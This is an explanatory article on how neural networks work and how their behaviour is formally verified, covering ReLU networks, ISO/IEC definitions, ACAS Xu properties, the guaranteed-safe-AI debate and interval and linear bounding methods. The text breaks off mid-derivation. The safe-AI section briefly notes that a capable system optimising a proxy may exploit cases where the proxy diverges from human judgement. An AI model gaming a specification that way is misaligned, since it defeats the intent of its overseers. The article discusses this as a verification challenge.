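# Verifying the behaviour of neural networks built from many simple units

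## Simple units and complex behaviour: how neural networks are described

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many small calculations of the same kind. The first list might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the second a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. ISO's *The basis of neural networks*, an introduction for the general public, lists uses including disease diagnosis, fraud detection, self-driving vehicles and chatbots.

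Each of a network's small calculations is easy to do on paper, but it is hard to foresee what thousands of them will do together. In a vehicle or a hospital, a wrong output can hurt someone, so engineers want to show, before a network goes into service, that its outputs will be acceptable for every input it may receive. How much they can show depends first on what kind of object a network is.

### From one unit to a network

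Artificial neuron, node, processing element and unit are four names for the small calculation, and "unit" is the shortest. A unit with k inputs computes

a = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wk·xk + b

y = g(a)

The numbers w1 to wk are the weights, one for each input, and they may be negative. The constant b is the bias, a is the activation, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. Gurney (2007), in *Neural networks for perceptual processing*, uses the logistic sigmoid for g, which is 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and maps any activation to a value between 0 and 1. Many later networks use a simpler function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns a if a is positive and 0 otherwise.

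A single unit can classify its inputs. Gurney gives the example of a unit with two inputs, both weights equal to 1, and an activation function g that jumps from 0 to 1 when the weighted sum passes 1.5. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the unit returns 1 only for the pair (1, 1), so it works as a logical AND. The line x1 + x2 = 1.5 separates the inputs for which it returns 1 from those for which it returns 0. A two-input unit of this kind can only separate its inputs with one straight line, whatever its weights. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.

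Engineers get more out of units by arranging them in layers. All the units in the first layer receive the same inputs, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. If x stands for the whole list of inputs, W1 and W2 for the tables of weights in two layers, and b1 and b2 for their lists of biases, then a network with one hidden layer computes

h = g(W1·x + b1)

y = W2·h + b2

A deeper network applies its layers in sequence, each to the output of the one before. If the layers are the functions f1 to fL, the network is the composition f(x) = fL(…f2(f1(x))…). This function f is the network's global behaviour, at least as long as the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs.

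The nonlinear function g prevents the network's layers from collapsing into one. Without g, and with the biases set to zero, two layers compute W2·(W1·x), which equals (W2·W1)·x, a single layer with one table of weights. A thousand linear layers collapse in the same way, and anyone could read the behaviour of the whole network off that single table. With g, the network can compute far more, but its behaviour can no longer be read this way.

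The weights of a large network are found by a training program rather than set by hand. The program uses examples, each of which pairs an input with a target output t. If the network returns y, the error on that example is (y − t)², and the total error E is the sum over all the examples. The program uses calculus to find the slope of E with respect to each weight, then repeatedly changes every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces E. For a single unit, the step after one example changes weight wi by α·g′(a)·(t − y)·xi, where α sets the size of the step and g′(a) is the slope of g at the current activation. Backpropagation extends the rule to hidden layers by carrying the error backwards from the output. Training may end in what Gurney calls a local minimum, where no small step reduces E although other weights would give a lower error.

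The error E is a sum over the training examples, so an input outside that set contributes nothing to it. For anyone verifying the network, a low E is therefore no evidence about such an input unless the network generalises, and the formula for E does not guarantee that it will. Gurney observes that a model which fits only its own examples is easy to build and of no real interest, since it amounts to a lookup table.

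### A network small enough to follow by hand

Two inputs and two ReLU units are enough to show behaviour that belongs to the whole network:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with x1 and x2 both between 0 and 1

The first unit has weights 1 and −1, the second has −1 and 1, and the output adds the two results. For the inputs 0.7 and 0.2, the first unit returns 0.5 and the second returns 0. For 0.2 and 0.7, the first returns 0 and the second returns 0.5, so the sum is still 0.5. The network computes |x1 − x2|, the distance between its two inputs.

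Neither unit computes a distance. The first returns 0 whenever x2 is the larger input, however far apart the two are. No single ReLU unit can compute the distance, whatever its weights and bias. If a unit ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b) did, it would return 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), so w1 + b = 1 and w2 + b = 1. It would also return 0 at (0, 0), so b could not be positive. But then its activation at (1, 1) would be w1 + w2 + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2, while the true distance there is 0. The distance therefore comes from combining the units, and inspecting one unit alone will not reveal it.

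At the four corners of its input square, this small network returns 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the values of exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both"), a logical function famous in the field's history.

### From McCulloch and Pitts to the present

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced the first artificial unit in 1943. According to Gurney, it took a weighted sum, as modern units do, and returned 1 if the sum passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the Perceptron, which kept the two-valued output but allowed arbitrary functions to process the inputs before the weighted sum.

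A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or because no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this limit in 1969 and also pointed to the weak computers of the time. The encyclopedia article *Artificial neural network* connects their work with a stagnation in research. Adding a hidden layer overcomes the limit. Gurney shows how two hidden units can each draw one line, and how an output unit can combine their outputs into a bent boundary.

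Hidden layers need a training method, and networks trained on examples became widespread in the 1980s. *Artificial Neural Networks and Cognitive Modelling* dates the rise of "connectionist" models to 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a collection of them. The word came from the study of the mind, where proponents of connectionism wanted to replace explanations of thought that relied on formal rules and sentence-like representations, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*. Physicists took an interest too. Sompolinsky (1988), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks*, described a network as a "large, highly interconnected assembly of simple elements" and recommended it as a model for studying cooperative behaviour.

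Several designs are now in use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), a standard on mathematical proof for networks, lists several, including piecewise linear networks, which use functions such as ReLU; recurrent networks, which keep an internal state as they work through a sequence; and transformers, the design behind current language models. Transformers use self-attention, a mechanism that computes during processing how much weight to give each part of the input.

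### What the standards define

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their fullest set of definitions for this subject in *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 34* (1999). It defines a neural network as a "network of primitive processing elements connected by weighted links with adjustable weights". Each element applies a nonlinear function to its input values and passes the result to other elements or out of the network. ISO/IEC has since withdrawn the 1999 document, but the definition is also in its 2015 general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 2382. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an ISO/IEC technical report on the robustness of neural networks, uses the definition from the 2015 vocabulary.

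The 1999 vocabulary defines an artificial neuron separately and more narrowly. The neuron's output must be "a nonlinear function of a linear combination of the input values", or g(w1·x1 + … + wk·xk). A unit that multiplies two of its inputs together therefore meets the definition of a network's element but not that of a neuron. The same is true of self-attention, because the weight it gives to one part of the input depends on the input itself, whereas a neuron's weights are fixed after training. The distance network f has a similar but smaller problem, because its last step only adds, and every element is supposed to be nonlinear. Applying a ReLU to the sum satisfies the definition without changing the output, since the sum is never negative.

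A network's weights are adjustable during training, but a proof about the network holds only for one fixed set of weights. The Glossary of Meteorology's *neural network* includes a second meaning of the term, a chip that contains the fully trained and unmodifiable system, for use in automatic sensors and controls. A fixed network of this kind is what an engineer can hope to verify. Retraining a network produces a different function, and the old proof no longer applies.

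In 1999, ISO/IEC described connectionism in terms of complex computations carried out by a network of simple processing elements, a great number of which work in parallel and exchange simple messages. The current AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), usually cited by its number, 22989, defines connectionism more briefly as a form of cognitive modelling that uses a network of "interconnected units that generally are ...". The word "generally" allows for more elaborate units, and the definition no longer says that the computation as a whole is complex. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the same text without modification in June 2023 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and CEN's rules oblige national standards bodies across Europe to adopt it.

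Textbook definitions are similar, but also say where a network's ability resides. Gurney describes a neural network as an "interconnected assembly of simple processing elements, units or nodes", loosely modelled on animal neurons. The network's ability lies in its connection strengths, which training has adapted to a set of examples. This helps readers who might otherwise look for that ability inside the units, which hold hardly any of it.

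*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) takes a more general definition from the systems engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. A system is an arrangement of parts that together exhibit "a stated behaviour or meaning that the individual constituents do not". The distance network fits this definition exactly, because its stated behaviour is |x1 − x2| and neither unit has that behaviour on its own. The word "stated" is awkward for a trained network. It was trained on examples, and nobody may have written down what the outputs should be for all the other inputs.

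### What the definitions leave out

These definitions list the parts and the connections, and sometimes add that the result is complex, but none explains how the global behaviour follows from the units. The closest is the entry for *neuron* in a glossary for an AI textbook, which says that each neuron is very simple but the overall behaviour can be very rich. That is true, but an engineer can't calculate anything from it.

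The omission is unavoidable in a definition this general. Nonlinear functions make networks what the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neural network* calls universal function approximators: with enough units and suitable weights, a network can approximate, as closely as one likes, practically any function an engineer would care about. Gurney cites results from the late 1980s showing that one hidden layer suffices, in principle, for any classification problem. Knowing that something is a neural network therefore rules out almost no behaviour. Gurney adds that these results prove only that suitable weights exist, and don't show how to find them or how many hidden units are needed.

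In a note to its 1999 vocabulary, ISO/IEC warned that the knowledge in a connectionist network is fragmented and hard to express as simple rules. Its 2021 report describes neural networks as hard to explain and sometimes unexpected in their behaviour "due to their non-linear nature", and TR 5469 makes a similar point about machine learning in general. Nonlinearity is only part of the explanation. A single sigmoid and the distance network are both nonlinear, but the sigmoid is easy to graph and the network behaves predictably. The difficulty starts when many nonlinear units feed into one another. For ReLU networks, it is possible to calculate how fast the number of cases grows.

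### Why the weights are not enough

Someone who has every weight of a network can compute its output for any one input, usually in a fraction of a second. But the questions that matter for safety are about all possible inputs, and there are too many to run the network on each. A 2023 ISO/IEC standard gives the number of colour images with p pixels, at 8 bits for each colour, as at most 256^(3p). For an image of two pixels by two, that limit is about 8 × 10^28.

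For a ReLU network, a better way to divide the work is to group inputs by which units they turn on. A unit is "on" when its activation is positive and "off" otherwise. An on unit passes its activation through unchanged, and an off unit returns 0. For all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern, the whole network therefore equals a single linear formula plus a constant. Two units have four conceivable patterns, which give the following results for f.

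| First unit | Second unit | Where it happens | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 greater than x2 | x1 − x2 |
| off | on | x2 greater than x1 | x2 − x1 |
| off | off | x1 equal to x2 | 0 |
| on | on | nowhere | none |

The first three rows completely describe the global behaviour and took a minute to write. But a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns. For 300 units, a small network by current standards, the maximum is about 2 × 10^90.

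Often far fewer than 2^n on/off patterns occur in a network of n units. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 units that is 45,151 regions, which a computer can easily go through. With more inputs, the number of patterns can reach 2^n. For example, if a network has n inputs between 0 and 1 and unit i computes ReLU(xi − 0.5), each unit switches independently of the others and all 2^n patterns occur. In deeper networks, the boundary at which a later unit switches depends on which earlier units are on, so it bends from region to region, and it is hard to tell from the weights which patterns are possible.

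The number of patterns is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The network made of units ReLU(xi − 0.5) has the maximum number of patterns, but it is easy to understand because its units never interact and can be analysed one at a time. The figure 2^n measures the work facing someone who has found no such shortcut, and training is not designed to produce weights that offer one.

### Verification, validation, and what a verifier can promise

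Showing that a network is fit for use has two parts, verification and validation. As ISO/IEC uses the terms in its 2021 report, verification is confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation is confirmation that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

Suppose a plant has two temperature sensors on the same pipe, and an engineer uses f to raise an alarm when their readings differ by more than 0.1. Showing that f returns the distance for every pair of readings is verification, and the table above does this. But both sensors could still fail in the same way and agree on a wrong temperature. The alarm would then stay silent while the plant was in danger, even though the network was correct. Finding this problem is part of validation, and studying the weights would not reveal it. Confusingly, machine-learning practitioners use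 "validation data" to mean the examples on which they compare candidate networks before choosing one. That comparison is a step in building the network, and it shows little about whether the chosen network suits its use.

Verifying a network first requires a domain and a specification. The domain is the set of inputs that the claim covers, which for f is the square with both inputs between 0 and 1. The specification is a precise statement of what the outputs must satisfy there. A formal method then analyses the question mathematically and yields, in the words of ISO/IEC, "either a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result". A counterexample is an input in the domain for which the network violates the specification. If the specification were that f must always stay below 0.9, the pair (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since f returns 1 there.

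A program that carries out such a method is a verifier, and two properties describe how far to trust it. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "inconclusive" is sound but useless. A program that tries random inputs and never reports a proof is also sound. It may find counterexamples, but it will run for ever if the property is true.

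Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because the number of on/off patterns is finite. A verifier can take each pattern in turn, find the linear formula that holds in it, and check that formula against the specification, which is a routine calculation when the specification consists of linear inequalities. But checking every pattern can take far too long. At a billion patterns a second, all the patterns of 300 units would take about 2 × 10^81 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Practical verifiers therefore try to rule out many patterns at once, or they give up completeness and may return no answer for a property that is true. This can happen even with f, if a verifier bounds its two units separately without accounting for the fact that they are never on together.

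## Stating what the network must do

The distance network's specification is to return |x1 − x2| for every pair of readings. Its designer knew this rule before choosing any weights. Hardly any trained network starts with such a specification. Engineers usually train a network because they can't write the rule down, so they have many examples of right answers but no statement for a verifier to check.

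### Five problems with a trained network

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety, lists five problems in verifying and validating AI systems. All five affect a network that uses images from a car's camera to detect whether a pedestrian is ahead.

The list begins with the "non-existence of an a priori specification". A railway signal's programmer can start from a rule, such as "the signal stays red while a train is on the track", and test the program against it. The developers of the pedestrian network start from labelled photographs. ISO/IEC describes such development as driven less by specifications and more by observation of data. If none of the photographs shows a person carrying a mattress, nobody has decided what the network should output for such a photograph.

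Engineers also cannot separate the network's behaviour into parts. In ordinary software, a team could keep the logic for night driving in its own module and recheck mainly that module after a change. The network uses the same weights by night and by day, so retraining it on more night photographs may also change its answers in daylight, and the developers have to check everything again.

Test coverage is limited, and a common measure of it, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, doesn't work for neural networks. A network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so testing it on a single photograph runs almost every line. A score of nearly 100% is therefore no evidence of how the network behaves on other images.

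Another difficulty is what ISO/IEC calls the system's "non-predictable nature". A trained network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but nobody can tell its answer for a new image without running it, and a tiny change to a correctly classified image may change the answer. For example, the network may report a pedestrian in one frame of a video and miss the same person in the next.

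The remaining problem is drift. The old photographs no longer represent what the network sees once electric scooters appear on the streets or the manufacturer fits a different camera. The network itself also changes if it keeps learning in service. ISO/IEC warns that its behaviour then moves away from what engineers rigorously tested, and that common cases can crowd out rare but critical ones.

More computing power buys more tests, and monitoring can catch some drift. Neither supplies the missing specification.

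### Domains and properties

ISO/IEC's 2023 standard on mathematical proof for networks requires engineers to describe a network's domain by clearly defined attributes. The standard gives the example of a system that captures faces. Each face must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, detection typically requires more than 70% of the face to be visible, and performance worsens when the camera is more than 30 degrees above the face or more than 20 degrees below it.

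An engineer can understand this domain, but a verifier can't use it directly because it must be stated as conditions on the network's input values. No simple inequality on pixel values separates faces that are 70% visible from faces that are 60% visible.

The standard then sets out four kinds of property. The examples use the temperature alarm, which sounds when two sensor readings differ by more than 0.1.

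| Property | What it concerns | For the temperature alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | whether the output stays the same when the inputs change | The alarm stays silent for all readings within 0.02 of 0.50 and 0.45 |
| Sensitivity | how much the output varies when the inputs change | If each reading moves by at most 0.01, the distance moves by at most 0.02 |
| Relevance | how much each input matters to the output, compared with the others | Both readings matter equally |
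| Reachability | whether a system can enter a given set of states in its environment | If the alarm opens a cooling valve, can the pipe still overheat? |

Stability and sensitivity are opposite descriptions of how a network's output responds to changes in its input. (A note in the standard confusingly describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its outputs when the input changes are informative.) Which one an engineer wants depends on the input change. The alarm should ignore electrical noise but respond to a real temperature difference, so somebody has to decide which changes should affect the output. According to ISO/IEC, a stability criterion therefore relies on existing information about the expected output.

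### Local robustness as a formula

Stability around a single input is the property that researchers most often verify, under the name of local robustness. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on a verifier for ReLU networks, defines it as follows. A network f is δ-locally robust at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ:  label(f(x′)) = label(f(x))

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single number of the input, and the label is the answer that the network's outputs select. For an image, the formula means that making each pixel brighter or darker by at most δ cannot change the answer.

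The temperature alarm sounds for readings of 0.5 and 0.3 because their difference, 0.2, is above the threshold of 0.1. If each reading can move by up to δ, the difference can shrink by up to 2δ, so the alarm is robust here for every δ below 0.05. For readings of 0.5 and 0.41, the alarm is silent, and it is robust only up to δ = 0.005. When the readings differ by exactly 0.1, the alarm is not robust for any positive δ.

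Any alarm that sounds for some readings and not for others has a boundary between them, and an input on the boundary cannot be robust. Engineers therefore can't require every pair of nearby inputs across the whole domain to get the same label. For a global version, *Reluplex* compares scores instead of labels. It requires each output to differ by at most ε whenever two inputs lie within δ of each other. The distance network satisfies this with ε = 2δ.

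Engineers can write down other properties just as exactly. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, builds a logic from linear inequalities, the words "and", "or" and "not", the phrases "for all" and "there exists", and the statement that network N returns y for input x. The complete specification of the distance network in this logic is

for all x1, x2, y: if N(x1, x2) = y, then either x1 ≥ x2 and y = x1 − x2, or x1 < x2 and y = x2 − x1

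Bollig uses the same logic to specify that a network sorts its inputs, or that two networks always choose the same class, in which case a small network could safely replace a large one. The logic can also express the fairness property that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle decide whether any sentence of this logic is true. Verification researchers maintain a common standard called VNN-LIB, and Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025.

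### ACAS Xu: engineers who knew what they wanted

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses measurements of its own aircraft (the "ownship") and another nearby (the "intruder") to give one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3.

The developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table, derived by treating encounters as a mathematical decision problem. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* describes the 45 networks that researchers trained to replace it, which need less than 3 megabytes in total.

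Two of the measurements select the network: the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers rounded to one of nine values. The chosen network receives the other five:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
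- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and returns a score for each piece of advice. The lowest score wins. *Reluplex* gives ten properties for these networks, numbered φ1 to φ10. This is φ3:

for all inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960

the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

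If an intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must not output "clear of conflict". The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, so that advice may well still be right.

Other properties specify the advice the network must give. It must advise "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left (φ5), and "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away (φ10).

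Engineers could write these properties because every input is a physical quantity, so a range of inputs corresponds to a situation they can picture, and because the table already contained an answer for each situation they had considered. They lacked assurance about the inputs in between. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this cannot rule out a fault at an input that was never simulated.

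### "Recognise a pedestrian"

A single pixel has no fixed meaning. It can be dark because of a coat, a shadow or a wet road, and no list of pixel ranges describes a person. Bollig points out that specifying when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that if we could do it, we probably wouldn't need a neural network to classify images of animals.

ISO/IEC makes the same distinction in its robustness standard. It gives air traffic collision avoidance as a case where engineers can specify global properties by stating valid input values, and notes that this is harder when individual inputs have no meaning. For changes in weather, lighting and so on, it recommends "relevant proxy specifications". To write one, engineers take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and require the same answer for every image near it. "Near" can mean small changes in brightness or, in the standard's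 example, rotations of a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees.

This requirement is useful, but it falls far short of requiring the network to recognise pedestrians. If the person in the photograph takes one step to the left, many pixels change by a large amount, and the new image falls outside the neighbourhood of small brightness changes. Proving robustness around ten thousand photographs covers ten thousand such neighbourhoods, but not the images outside them. A larger δ covers more images, but eventually the neighbourhood includes images in which no human could see a pedestrian, and requiring the same answer for those makes no sense.

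Robustness also doesn't imply correctness. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust around every image. Starting from correctly classified photographs excludes that network, but people must first label the photographs. Around an unlabelled image, a proof of robustness may only show that the network makes the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood.

### When the proved property is the wrong one

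Even for ACAS Xu, where the inputs have clear meanings, it is easy to read too much into a property. Properties φ1 and φ2 both apply when the intruder is more than 55,900 feet away and much slower than the ownship, but neither requires the network to advise "clear of conflict". φ1 requires only that the score for that advice be at most 1500, and φ2 requires only that it not be the highest of the five scores, since the highest score marks the worst advice.

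*Reluplex* reports a proof of φ1 for 41 of the 45 networks and counterexamples to φ2 for 35, so at least 31 networks are in both groups. Their score for "clear of conflict" provably stays under the limit, but for some distant, slow intruder they rank "clear of conflict" below every possible turn. A proof of φ1 therefore doesn't show that a network treats such an intruder as harmless.

The counterexamples turned out to reveal a mistake in φ2 itself. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to continue even when the intruder is far away. The engineers later judged this acceptable. Because counterexamples can reveal such mistakes, it is worth running a verifier on requirements that nobody is yet sure of.

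Property φ3 has a different weakness. It covers only distances at which advice would come too late to prevent a collision between aircraft at the same height. Two aircraft that meet head-on at these speeds close at more than 1,900 feet a second, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. In that time even a strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees. The property would also accept a turn in either direction. It is still reasonable to require a warning at this distance, because a network that reported "clear" would plainly be defective.

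The fairness property for loans has a similar gap. A network can give the same decision to applicants who differ only in ethnicity and still use their postcode, which in many cities is a good predictor of ethnicity. The bank could therefore be discriminating even if the proof is correct. Finding this gap is part of validation and requires someone who knows about lending.

### Specifying safety for general AI systems

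A general AI system answers questions on any subject and may act on its own, so its users cannot list the situations it will meet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes giving such systems quantitative safety guarantees. In its design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

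The world model is the main addition to what ACAS Xu needed. Without one, engineers can only specify how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, as φ3 does. A specification about harm has to cover outcomes, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what happens after somebody follows it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through a trained simulator nobody can inspect, to models that human experts have fully audited and models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to an encoding of everything people might want in every context. The proposal does not require a specification that complete. Its nearer-term examples include machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that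 provably cannot make certain pathogens.

The paper acknowledges that specification is hard. Engineers can often find a proxy for harm that is easy to measure and normally matches human judgement. But a capable system that optimises for the proxy may find the cases where the two differ, an effect known as Goodhart's law. One way round this is to specify the whole system instead of the network inside it. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but engineers can formalise "the car does not hit anyone" in terms of positions and speeds if they have a good enough model of the car, the road and the people.

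Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubted that such models are coming soon for the threats that matter most. Proofs are about symbols, and we are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology. The computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was formally verified, but the guarantee covered the computer's design and not the landing.

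Dickson's main example is the DNA synthesiser. To prove that a sequence is harmless, someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation of one deliberately minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Even with a perfect model, the proof would need measurements of a particular body to start from. Social harms look harder still. A genuine photograph posted out of context can mislead, so whether it counts as misinformation depends on who sees it and what they already believe.

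Dickson also pointed out that a customer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to know that their machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden defect or back door.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a system provably meets the specification for n steps within the model, then the system meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound falls quickly as n grows. If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability after a thousand steps is only about 37%.

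To model people, the paper suggests allowing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each of them. This avoids having to predict what any person will do. The set is hard to choose. If it includes everything a person might do with a piece of advice, hardly any useful advice will pass, but the guarantee does not cover any behaviour left out.

The authors' broadest reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but a team that releases a system gradually and watches for trouble can discover that an assumption was wrong without having formalised it, whereas a proof needs the assumption in mathematical form from the start. Steve Omohundro, one of the authors, gave Dickson the more practical answer that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that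 can be verified. This works best for things people build, such as login systems, and helps less with the human body.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objected that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Max Tegmark, another of the proposal's authors, defended the programme with an example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method had extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for adding numbers and rewritten it as ordinary code, and a proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark concluded that it should be illegal to deploy artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. The demonstration is impressive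 as a way of extracting code from a network, but everyone already knows the specification for addition.

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, has since changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme, which Dalrymple directed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so there was little point in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the work. The programme would instead widen its toolkit for mathematical assurance, and a formally verified firewall was a leading candidate for a first demonstration.

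The programme's original plan aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme is starting with cybersecurity, where verified software components have already withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature.

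This is a partial concession to the critics, since software is where Dickson expected formal verification to keep working. The difficulty also shifts to the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann writes that trust concentrates there as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and that people have to examine them carefully. The plan includes research on how the people affected by a system can agree on acceptable risks, and on how an outsider can tell that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which was Dickson's worry about the machine on the bench.

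World models remain the weakest part. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models which a verifier can analyse, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error such a model introduces. *AI and World Models* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that a world model for certifiable AI must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. According to Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), accurate prediction will not be enough to show that a model is safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or later updates.

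It can also be unclear what to check a world model against. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that existing measures of quality often assume a reference model, and that in some situations nobody can determine which model is correct. The ACAS Xu engineers could compare their networks with a lookup table, but nobody has such a table for the effects of a chatbot's advice.

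## Proving a property for every input

A verifier of the distance network f covers every pair of readings at once by calculating with sets of values. The ways of describing a set that take the least computation discard the relationships between values, but some proofs depend on those relationships.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method records the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. Write z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 for the activations of the two units. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the calculation runs as follows:

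z1 is in [−1, 1] and z2 is in [−1, 1]

ReLU(z1) is in [0, 1] and ReLU(z2) is in [0, 1]

f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) is in [0, 2]

The same rule works for any weighted sum. The sum is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit, and it is lowest when these limits are swapped. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the two ends of the output interval. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

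The interval method proves that f ≤ 2 but fails to prove that f ≤ 1.5, although f never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require z1 and z2 both to be 1, which is impossible because they always add up to zero. The method describes each activation with a separate interval, so it loses the relationship between them after the first step.

The loss of precision grows with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) replaced a tighter method with intervals in parts of some digit-recognition networks. The output bounds did not change noticeably in a two-layer network, but they changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six.

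Intervals give much tighter bounds on small domains. Suppose x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.2. Then z1 is in [0.3, 0.5], so the first unit is on throughout, and z2 is in [−0.5, −0.3], so the second is off throughout. Researchers call such units stable. With both units stable, f is x1 − x2, and the interval [0.3, 0.5] is exact. Local robustness is easier to prove than a property of the whole domain in large part because most units may never switch near a single input.

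### Linear bounds

A better method bounds each unit by a straight line in its activation. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

ReLU(z) ≥ λ·z, for any λ between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's bent graph and lies above everything in between. For l = −1 and u = 1 it is (z + 1)/2. Adding the upper bounds for the two units gives

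f ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the bounds are still formulas in x1 and x2. This proves f ≤ 1.5, and no upper bound could be tighter, since f(1, 0) = 1.

In a deeper network, the CROWN method works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with a line that bounds it, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats this until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. The maximum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs when each input is at whichever end of its range makes the total larger.

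The lower bound leaves λ open, and the choice matters. For f it gives

f ≥ λ1·(x1 − x2) + λ2·(x2 − x1) = (λ1 − λ2)·(x1 − x2)

With λ1 = 1 and λ2 = 0, this can be as low as −1. With λ1 = λ2, it is 0, which is the true minimum of f. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of all the units step by step to tighten the final bound. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the adjustment early may leave the bound looser but still valid.

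### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds have limits too. Take the claim that f ≤ x1 + x2. It is true, because the distance between two non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum. But the linear bound yields only

f − x1 − x2 ≤ 1 − x1 − x2

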